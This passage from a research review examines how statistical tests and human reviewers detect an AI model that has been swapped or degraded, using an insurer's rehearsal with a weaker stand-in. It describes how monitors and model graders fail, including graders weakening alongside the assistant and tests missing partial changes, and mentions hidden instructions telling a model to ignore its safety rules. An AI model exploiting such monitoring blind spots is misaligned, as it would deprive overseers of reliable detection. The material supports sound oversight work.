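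Prediction also required many faults per person, more than a short exercise can supply. With the earlier figures, each handler sees two of the stand-in's errors in an afternoon, so it would take 50 afternoons to reach the 100 that gave the airport a reliability of 0.7. Handlers may need a different number, depending on how much they vary in skill. One afternoon would almost certainly be too short to judge individuals, but it could be enough to judge the team. Forty handlers would see about 80 errors between them, and if they caught 64, the insurer could estimate the team's catch rate for those errors at 80%, plus or minus about nine percentage points.

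The errors must also not be too easy to catch. At the airport, the scores became less informative once the average hit rate passed 90%. If handlers catch nearly all of a stand-in's errors, the insurer should use a less degraded stand-in or harder claims. The insurer can check this in a trial with a few handlers before the main exercise.

The resemblance between artificial and real faults matters most when the exercise also trains people, as the experiment with Ts and Os shows. Airports got useful measurements even though screeners considered a third of the images unrealistic. An exercise meant to train people should therefore use the actual backup model or a copy of a known fault where possible.

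A more basic problem is that all of these studies are about catching individual faults. A screener decides whether one bag contains a threat, and a test passes or fails on one piece of code. Nobody asked the screeners to detect that the X-ray machine itself had become less accurate, which would be the equivalent of noticing that a shared model has got worse. The results therefore give more support for planting wrong drafts to measure how often people catch them than for using a stand-in to measure whether people notice a model's decline, which is the main reason to build a stand-in.

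Noticing is also much harder to measure reliably, because each exercise produces only one result for whether the team recognized and reported the change, however many drafts the handlers read. Two exercises a year would produce ten results in five years, and the staff, the assistant and the reference model would all have changed in that time.

Each field had something real, or nearly real, to check its artificial faults against. Airports had covert tests, software engineers had records of past bugs, and vision researchers had photographs of actual bad weather. An insurer could start a similar collection by storing its assistant's drafts. When a provider confirms a fault and gives the dates, the insurer could pick out the wrong drafts from that period, mix them with good ones and see whether the handlers who did well against the stand-in also catch the real errors. Collecting enough wrong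 drafts might take months after a fault like the misrouting at Anthropic, which at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

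## Experiments on detecting a changed model by statistics

Healthy models also produce bad answers, so anyone who suspects a decline has to see enough answers to rule out chance. This applies whether a claims handler or a statistician reviews the answers or a dashboard tracks them.

### How many answers an observer needs

Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and then falls to 85%. To detect the fall, an observer grades n answers from before and n from after, and compares the two shares. A standard formula gives n:

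n = 2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). This gives n = 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 × 7.84 / 0.05² = 686, so the observer needs about 690 answers before and 690 after. Someone who reads only 20 answers from each period would see, on average, two errors before the fall and three after.

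Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. This makes faults that affect only part of the traffic very hard to find. The following figures assume that affected answers are five points worse, which is a guess. If 16% of requests reach the weakened model, as in the worst hour of Anthropic's misrouting, the average falls by only 0.8 points, and the observer needs about 23,000 answers on each side. At 0.8% of requests, the share at which that misrouting began, the observer needs nearly nine million.

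The insurer can detect the change more easily if all its traffic goes to the stand-in. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% correct takes about 435 graded drafts from each model, and the handlers produce 800 drafts in an afternoon. Detecting a fall to 92%, close to the loss Anthropic measured from its brevity instruction, takes about 1,060 from each, which is more than an afternoon's drafts.

A reference set reduces the number of cases needed because both models answer the same ones. If the weaker model newly fails 6% of the cases and newly passes 1%, the net loss is again five points, but about 220 cases are enough to detect it. This is because the observer only has to compare the cases whose results changed. The insurer must have stored the healthy model's answers beforehand.

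In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) derives a similar limit for a monitor that tracks the last 20 answers in a conversation. If normal accuracy is known to be 80%, the monitor can reliably detect only falls of about 24 points or more. Pooling six conversations reduces this limit to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5. A monitor that checks after every answer has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold, which raises the limit for one conversation to 38 points. In simulations of the alarm methods Şenol used, a 100-turn conversation was long enough to detect only falls of about 50 points or more.

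### Comparing the wording of answers

These calculations all require someone to judge first whether each answer is right. Several research groups avoid this step by testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model, regardless of their quality. Even a quantized copy that gets as many answers right as the original may choose different words, and software can compare words with little computation.

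Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. The tester compares answers from the service today with answers from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date. In the main experiments, the researchers requested about ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages.

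The software compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates:

difference = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, and an old and a new answer match at 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether 6 is unusually large, the software mixes the answers, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

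The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantized models and models with a hidden statistical watermark in their text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit copies. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Complete model swaps were the easiest to detect. The test detected swaps among 13 models 100% of the time, except for some pairs within the Llama family. For example, it detected swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial Llama services in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave detectably different answers from the published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

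Cai and colleagues got weaker results with quantized copies. On smaller models, the test detected 8-bit copies less than 20% of the time, often little more than its 5% false-alarm rate. They also trained text classifiers, programs that learn to recognize which model wrote a text, to tell 8-bit copies from the originals. The classifiers were right 49–52% of the time, no better than guessing.

### Ranking each answer against a healthy copy

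The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) requires only one answer per prompt from the service, but it also requires a healthy local copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, the local copy generates 100 answers. The test then scores these and the service's answer by how predictable their tokens are to the local copy, using the logarithm of each token's rank in the local copy's list of likely next tokens.

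If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local copy's answers. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. If they bunch together, for example because the service's answers usually contain less predictable words, the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the method does not require the service and the local copy to use the same random seed.

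The researchers varied the share of requests sent to a changed model from none to all and averaged the detection rate over those shares. On 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 9 billion weights, their test averaged 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for Gao and colleagues' test. On 8-bit copies of two of the models, neither test averaged more than 0.09.

Hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. Those instructions are drastic, so a harness change like Anthropic's word limit might be harder to detect. The rank-based test also detected changes within one pass of fine-tuning on 500 examples.

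The service has to answer only 100 short requests, but the local machine has to generate 10,000 answers. The insurer's main obstacle is that it rents a closed model and cannot run a local copy.

### Watching a single token

The cheapest tests need only one token of output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a token, and services that return log-probabilities usually list them for 5 to 20 tokens.

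Tokens' log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, because other customers' requests and differences between machines affect the calculation. The test therefore collects ten replies from each period, averages each token's log-probability and measures how far the averages have moved. It then uses random reshuffling to check whether they have moved more than they normally vary.

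To measure how small a change such tests can detect, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. It makes 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The researchers applied it to five models with up to 8 billion weights. By their standard for good detection, their test could detect the deletion of about one weight in 1,000. A set of 100 algebra questions could detect the deletion of one in 16, and Gao and colleagues' test could detect deletion only when half the weights were missing. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less, was hard to detect with any of the methods.

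Many services do not return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, 23% of the reachable services returned them, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. Anthropic's service did not return them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, remove this requirement with a test called B3IT. It looks for prompts that leave a model almost exactly undecided between two first tokens, which the paper calls border inputs. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, explains why these prompts are so sensitive. If two tokens have raw scores z₁ and z₂, then:

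probability of token 1 / probability of token 2 = e^((z₁ − z₂) / temperature)

Suppose two tokens have tied scores and a small update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds move from 1:1 to about 1.01:1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, they move to about 22,000:1, so the model gives the higher-scoring token practically every time.

B3IT sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose output token varies. It then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of tokens. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each and compares the new mix with the recorded one. If an unchanged model chose between two tokens with equal odds on each prompt, only about one check in 1,000 would show no variation on any of the five.

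The table compares the tests on TinyChange. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score of 0.9 means that 90% of the time, a randomly chosen check of a changed model shows a larger difference than a randomly chosen check of an unchanged one. The B3IT result comes from a later experiment with nine models, so its comparison with the other rows is approximate.

| Test | What it reads | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
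|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Whether each answer is right | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Up to 50 tokens per answer | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | One token of text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

These prices are low enough for continuous monitoring, whereas cost has been a problem for larger benchmarks. DailyBench, an earlier project, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

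The insurer could probably afford B3IT, but it may not work on the insurer's model. The researchers found border inputs on 73–78% of the 131 cheap services they tested. Two of the services hid the model's reasoning, so the test could not read the first token the model produced. The insurer's model could present the same problem, since many current models reason before they answer.

### Changes found in live services

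Chauvin and colleagues also ran both tests on commercial services. They used log-probability tracking to check 189 services hourly, some for more than four months, and flagged 37 suspected changes. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

B3IT found lasting changes on 8 of 53 services over 23 days. Together AI's public log explains one of them. On January 29, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter one.

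An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise more than one false alarm a day. The researchers therefore flagged a change in the live log-probability tracking only if the measured difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This threshold prevents most false alarms but may miss small changes, so the TinyChange scores overstate what the insurer could expect from an hourly alarm.

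All these tests can also miss a change that affects only some requests. If the gateway sends a random 10% of requests to the stand-in, only one or two of B3IT's 15 requests will reach it, and one unusual token is weak evidence of a change. During an exercise, the monitor's requests must pass through the gateway rule that makes the swap. Otherwise the monitor will keep testing the healthy model.

An ordinary stand-in is a poor test of such a monitor because a complete swap is the easiest change to detect. A monitor that detects a swap to a smaller model could still miss the next update. A better exercise would follow the design of TinyChange, with a series of changes, each about half the size of the last, to find the smallest one the monitor reliably detects. An insurer with a closed model could instead halve the share of traffic sent to the stand-in each time.

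### Swaps in the middle of a conversation

The stand-in may also be harder to recognize if it takes over a conversation that the reference model began. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, November 2026) reported that models imitate the style of earlier replies in a conversation, including replies that another model wrote.

The experiment used eight-turn conversations, where a turn is one request and one reply. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the first four replies, and another model wrote the rest. A text classifier judged whether the fifth reply came from Sonnet, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 6–10% of Sonnet's own replies. When Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model, wrote every reply, the classifier flagged the fifth one 87% of the time. When Haiku took over from Sonnet, this fell to 54%.

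The size of the effect varied from model to model. The detection rate for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 97% to 72% when it took over from Sonnet, but only from 98% to 92% when it took over from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also remained easy to recognize after Sol, at 94%.

To find the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier replies while keeping the next request the same. The substitute resembled the original model much less when another model had restated those replies in its own words, and it moved toward a third model when they were in that model's style. Some of the resemblance faded within a turn or two, but part was still measurable at turn 12.

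A swap at one o'clock therefore does not give every handler at the insurer the same test. Someone who starts a new claim at five past one sees the stand-in's style, while a colleague halfway through a long claim may see replies that still resemble the usual assistant's, even if they contain more mistakes. Tian measured how well software recognizes a model, so the effect on people may differ. The experiment also did not measure whether the substitute's answers became more accurate as their style changed.

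The right time for the swap depends on the purpose of the exercise. A realistic rehearsal should include some mid-conversation swaps, because a provider's update can take effect while conversations are open. These swaps also weaken one of the side signals, the change in writing style. To compare handlers fairly, the insurer should switch each of them at the start of a new claim. In either case, it should record when each conversation began and report conversations begun before the swap separately from those begun after it.

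The end of the exercise also needs care, because a reference model that resumes the stand-in's conversations may imitate its style and build on its mistakes. Even a model's own earlier replies can lower its accuracy. In Şenol's experiment with 48 math problems that users revealed piece by piece, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% when it was given only the user's messages and 69% when it was also given its previous replies. The insurer should therefore have someone check the drafts written during the exercise, then start new conversations with the reference model.

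Long conversations also cause false alarms. Tian used Gao and colleagues' test to compare nine models' answers in long conversations with the same models' answers in new conversations. The test wrongly reported a different model in 55–100% of trials, depending on the model. An engineer who stores a sample from a healthy model for later comparison should therefore collect both samples under the same conditions.

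Tian proposes a test called LINEUP, in which the tester sends the conversation history to the healthy model four times at each turn and ranks the suspect reply among the four new ones. Over four turns, the test detected 81% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of conversations that Sonnet or Sol had written throughout. The 16 extra requests cost about $0.45 with Sonnet. When the comparison replies were two to four days old, the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 unchanged conversations.

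The insurer could use LINEUP during an exercise to measure how recognizable its stand-in is, because the reference model is still running. If the shared model itself got worse, the insurer could not use LINEUP in the same way, because the provider's service would no longer supply undegraded replies for comparison.

### Change without harm, and harm without change

A detected change may be harmless. Zhu and colleagues found a service whose answers always lacked the leading space. Gao and colleagues' test compares texts position by position, so the missing space shifted every character and the test reported a different model every time. With the space restored, the detection rate fell to 21%. Log-probability tracking also flagged a change in which the tokens looked different but had the same probabilities, probably because the provider had only changed how it converts tokens to text.

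Even when the model has changed, these tests do not show whether it has become better or worse. An update that fixes how the model handles the insurer's flood claims would trigger B3IT just as a harmful one would. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using cheap tests to decide when to start a more thorough investigation. For the insurer, that would mean running the reference set after an alarm and grading a sample of recent drafts.

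Accuracy can also collapse while the model stays the same. Şenol gave three models 100-turn tasks, such as keeping a budget or tracking stock in several warehouses, where every turn had an exact, checkable answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When the software replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current figures, accuracy over the whole task was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The weights were the same in both versions, so B3IT, which sends only short separate prompts, would presumably have detected no change.

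Common quality metrics did not reveal the collapse either. Şenol tracked several that don't require knowing the correct answer. Consistency measures how often repeated answers to a question agree, coherence measures whether the reasoning steps contradict one another, and stability measures how similar the reasoning is when the model repeats the task. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, the only model in the study with complete data on all three.

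| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Once a wrong figure was in the conversation, the model could reason from it clearly and repeatedly. The insurer's assistant could do the same after misreading the customer's share of a loss. Every later draft might agree with the earlier ones, so a dashboard that measures agreement would show no problem.

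The study used arithmetic and record-keeping tasks and did not include the strongest current models, so a newer assistant might fail later or less often. The results still give the insurer a reason to test its metrics before relying on them. An engineer could run a batch of drafts with known errors through the dashboard and check whether the scores fall.

### A model that grades its own work

Many monitoring systems use a second model to grade live answers, since people cannot read them all. If the grader also runs on the shared model, a real failure can weaken the grader too, so an exercise that degrades only the assistant's model makes the monitoring look better than it is.

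Suppose the insurer's grader normally flags 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of good ones. A weakened grader might flag 50% of the wrong drafts and 3% of the good ones. These rates are invented to illustrate what could happen to the 800 drafts from one afternoon.

| Afternoon | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts flagged | Good drafts flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 | 32 | 38 | 70 |
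| Only the assistant gets worse | 80 | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| The assistant and the grader get worse | 80 | 40 | 22 | 62 |

In the exercise, the total rises from 70 to 100, which might set off an alarm. In the real failure, it falls to 62, so the dashboard shows an improvement even though twice as many drafts are wrong.

A weakened grader could also become too strict and flag many good drafts, which would at least attract attention. Nobody appears to have measured which failure is more common when a shared model gets worse. The closest evidence comes from *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, in which Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce compared model graders with three human raters on 209 recordings of a customer-support voice agent.

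Researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader of a voice agent's recordings and changed nothing else. The new grader ranked the recordings about as well as the old one, but scored several aspects of them markedly lower than people did. On a dashboard, the change could look like a decline in the voice agent's performance.

Model graders can also miss faults that are obvious to people. When Sayyad and colleagues distorted eight recordings, human raters lowered their audio clarity scores for all eight, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its clarity score for none. It did lower its score for the naturalness of the speech on four. The test was small and covered only audio, and a grader of insurance letters would miss different faults.

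To rehearse the failure of a shared model, the insurer should switch the assistant and the grader to the stand-in at the same time. It could also run the exercise once with a healthy grader and once with a weakened one, to see how much of its detection depends on the grader. A grader from another developer would offer some protection in a real failure, but different models often make the same mistakes, so such a grader might still approve some of the assistant's wrong drafts.

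The insurer can check the grader separately by having it mark the same set of human-marked drafts every day. If it normally flags 80 of 100 wrong drafts and one day flags only 50, the grader has almost certainly changed. A drop to 75 could be chance, and the insurer would need a larger set to find out.

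## Experiments on whether people notice worse AI output

Claims handlers decide whether to send each draft letter by reading it, because they cannot run a statistical test on it. Most experiments on people study that kind of decision. Researchers show participants AI advice that is sometimes wrong and mark their answers, which measures how often people catch single errors. Only a few experiments also show whether people noticed that the AI as a whole was weak or had got worse, and none of them tracked whether anyone reported it.

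### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. The participants were 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelancing website, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. They decided whether to offer each applicant an interview based only on mathematical ability, and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. The applications used data on people whose mathematical ability had been tested in an OECD survey, so the right decisions were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

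Recruiters were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group had no AI, and another had an "AI" that simply reported the right answer. The other two had real algorithms from an earlier project, in which about 400 software engineers had tried to predict the same mathematics scores. The better algorithm, the most accurate from that project, was right about 85% of the time. The weaker one combined two middling entries and was right about 75% of the time.

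In the instructions, Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was and described even the weaker one as "performing well", with some mistakes on close calls. Recruiters then judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback. Dell'Acqua left out 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check.

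In the table, each figure for a group with AI is the result of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| AI's accuracy | Followed the advice | Right decisions | Score from 1 to 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. Some of the extra care wore off. They spent about 12 seconds longer per application than the group without AI in the first 16 scored applications, but only about 8 seconds longer in the last 16. They also opened slightly more sections of each application, but that difference could easily be chance.

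The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm decided correctly about one percentage point more often than those with the better one, and a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time if the two algorithms had the same effect. On the score from 1 to 10, which also counts confidence, recruiters with the weaker algorithm led by 0.2 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and says recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed the others, which is more than these figures support.

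Recruiters with the better algorithm made their larger mistake by rejecting good advice, although the experiment's title suggests that they trusted the AI too much. They rejected the algorithm's advice about 26% of the time, but it was wrong in only about 15% of cases. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%.

Dell'Acqua also reports that most of the weaker algorithm's benefit came from experienced recruiters. That algorithm raised the share of right decisions by 3.1 percentage points among recruiters who said they had considerable experience, and by 0.4 points among the rest. The better algorithm raised it by 1.0 point among the experienced recruiters and 2.5 points among the rest. These estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference between the groups. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the near-perfect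 AI, probably because they overruled it more often.

### Why a sudden decline is a different test

Dell’Acqua explains the idea behind the experiment with a simple model. Checking an application takes effort, which the model values at C, a fraction of what a right decision is worth. P is the recruiter's estimate, after seeing the AI's advice, of the chance that the applicant is good enough. The recruiter checks only if:

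C < P < 1 − C

If C is 0.1, a check is worth the effort when the advice leaves the recruiter 85% sure, but not when it leaves the recruiter 95% sure. In the second case, the recruiter accepts being wrong one time in 20. A more accurate AI leaves people surer, so they check less. In the model, a check always gives the right answer, but recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, so careful checking in this experiment was often worse than following the better algorithm.

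In the model, people decide whether to check based on how accurate they believe the AI is. The recruiters knew their AI's accuracy from the instructions and had eight practice cases to confirm it. A claims handler whose assistant drops from 95% to 90% correct at one o'clock still believes it is 95% correct. Suppose checking a draft takes effort worth 8% of the value of getting it right. The handler would start checking if they knew about the drop, but because they don't, they keep sending drafts unchecked.

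The recruiters with weak AI therefore resemble handlers who have already been warned. Their extra ten seconds suggest what people do once they know a model is weak, but not how long they take to find out.

An exercise could measure the two things separately. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, used AI that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time and told only some participants how accurate it was. The insurer could switch all its handlers to the stand-in and tell only half of them. If the informed half caught 80% of the wrong drafts and the others caught 50%, the 30-point gap would estimate how much a prompt warning improves detection. The two halves would have to work apart, because a single remark about the switch would spoil the comparison.

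### Professionals given wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested directly whether people catch errors in AI advice by deliberately inserting them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases.

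Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty advice scored 73.3%. The graders did not know which advice each physician had received. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, plus or minus about six. The faulty advice affected only half the cases, so if the physicians did as well as usual on the rest, they lost about 28 points on the affected ones. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, lists 50 participants, six more than the published results include, which could matter in a trial this small.

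The physicians accepted many wrong answers even though all of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the training helped.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, and the most experienced did so 45.5% of the time.

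Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 1,074 people in total. Several of them recorded each person's answer before and after the advice, so Liu could calculate the damage as follows, using only the cases in which the AI was wrong:

change = accuracy after the advice − accuracy before it

One of the five, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), studied 223 dermatologists. In another, 244 non-experts answered questions about art. Each participant judged 24 images, and the AI was wrong about five of them.

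| Participants | Cases with wrong advice | Comparison | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 3 of 6 | 84.9% with error-free advice | 73.3%, averaged over all six cases |
| Radiologists with least experience | 12 of 50 | 79.7% with right advice | 19.8% |
| Radiologists with most experience | 12 of 50 | 82.3% with right advice | 45.5% |
| Dermatologists | 5 of 24 | 51.0% before the advice | 43.9% |
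| People judging art | 5 of 24 | 51.2% before the advice | 34.0% |

The rows use different baselines, so they cannot be used to rank the professions. Correct advice raises people's scores, so a drop looks larger when measured from their scores with correct advice than from their scores without advice.

The dermatologists seem to have resisted wrong advice well, but they also resisted correct advice. They kept their initial answer 85% of the time when it was right and the AI was wrong, but accepted the AI's correction only 10% of the time when their initial answer was wrong and the AI was right. In the art study, the people who did best with wrong advice tended to do worse with correct advice. If an insurer counted only the bad drafts its handlers caught, a handler who ignored the assistant altogether would get the highest score.

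Liu also shows why people's answers before they see the advice matter. In a trip-planning experiment with 258 people, wrong advice lowered average accuracy only from 47.3% to 45.7%. Final accuracy in the cases with wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, but most people who did the harder versions had been wrong before they saw the advice, so their low scores don't show that they were much more open to bad advice. If a handler misses an error about a marine policy, the insurer should find out whether the handler already knew the rule. Otherwise it may mistake a gap in knowledge for over-reliance.

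### Experience, training and rare errors

Experience usually helps people resist wrong advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners who knew dermatology were better at rejecting false results about skin lesions, although only 10% of the 50 doctors surveyed disagreed with a wrong diagnosis. In *Do as AI say*, physicians with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with the advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

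Inexperienced staff may also lose more when a good model gets worse. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. The insurer's newest handlers may depend most on the assistant and be least able to tell when it is wrong. An exercise that uses only volunteers from the senior team would miss these effects.

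Training people to judge their own performance may not help much when the AI is wrong. Liu's reanalysis includes a logic experiment with 249 people, some of whom took a tutorial on judging their performance. Those who had misjudged their performance before the tutorial judged it more accurately afterwards. But the tutorial made no detectable difference to the share of right answers on questions where the AI was wrong.

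These experiments used far higher error rates than most real failures would produce. Wrong advice made up 21% to 50% of cases, while the insurer's stand-in gets 10% of drafts wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with natural errors, in which eight pathologists reviewed cases with and without a diagnostic model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

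That share is much smaller than the radiologists' results would suggest. The model's real mistakes may have been easier to recognize than errors researchers choose to mislead people, or the pathologists may have been better at the task. The airport research suggests that rarity alone should have made the errors harder to catch.

Few of these experiments can show whether people notice a general decline, because most participants see only a handful of wrong answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial with ChatGPT-4o, enrolled 72 physicians to test a prompt meant to discourage uncritical acceptance of AI output, but it too gave each physician only six cases.

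### Advice that gets worse partway through

A chess experiment comes closest to swapping in a worse model partway through an exercise. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 100 people who each solved 30 puzzles after three practice puzzles. Participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. In one group, the AI was right 80% of the time for the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time for the last ten. In the other group, its accuracy started at 20% and rose to 80%.

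In Liu's reanalysis, the group whose AI got worse chose good final moves 69.6% of the time in puzzles 11 to 20. That share fell to 20.8% in the next five puzzles and rose to 32.8% in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion were about as good as before, so harder puzzles or tired players do not explain the drop.

Liu summarizes the damage by dividing each later score by the earlier one and averaging the results, with any score above the earlier level counted as 1:

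retained performance = average of (score in each block / score before the change)

The players scored 20.8 and 32.8 in the two blocks, compared with 69.6 earlier. They therefore retained 30% and 47% of their earlier performance, or about 38% on average. Only 4 of the 48 players with an adequate starting score got back to at least 90% of it in the last five puzzles.

This measure would suit the insurer badly. If the share of correct letters that handlers send falls from 98% to 95%, wrong letters more than double, from 2 in 100 to 5 in 100, but by this measure handlers still retain 97% of their performance. For work with a low error rate, the insurer should compare the errors that reach customers.

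The players' partial recovery suggests that people can adapt without an announcement, but the conditions made adapting easier. The AI's accuracy fell by 60 percentage points, so about eight of the last ten suggestions were wrong, and the players received feedback. A claims handler would have to read about 80 of the stand-in's drafts, or four afternoons' worth, to see eight wrong ones, and might never learn that they were wrong. It is also unclear whether the players concluded that the AI had changed or just became warier after several bad moves.

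A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributes such lapses to how people divide their attention. The review, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes, covered automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. It gives the same explanation for complacency, a tendency to rely on the machine, and automation bias, a tendency to adopt its advice without checking. On this account, a handler with a full queue will miss more of the stand-in's errors than the same handler on a quiet day, even with the same trust in the assistant.

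The evidence is mixed for the expectation that a long run of good advice makes a decline harder to notice. All the radiologists received ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, so the study cannot show what effect that run had. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites an experiment in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones. Neither result rules out a stronger effect after months of reliable drafts, a condition no short experiment can reproduce.

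### Judging a model's overall quality

People are poor judges of how often an AI is right, even when asked directly. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants did two batches of ten tasks with an AI that was right 80% of the time. In both batches, they estimated on average that it had got 5.8 of the ten right, with a standard deviation of nearly two tasks.

Such estimates would be too rough to reveal a realistic decline. For the insurer, a fall from 95% to 90% correct means half a draft fewer correct in every ten, which one handler's estimate would not show. Even the average of forty estimates would have a standard error of about 0.3 drafts, so a change of half a draft between two days could be mistaken for noise. Asking handlers every Friday how good the assistant was could reveal a collapse, but not a loss of the size providers have measured.

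Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing two models. It describes a week-long market in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every employee had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. None of the participants knew about this difference until after the survey.

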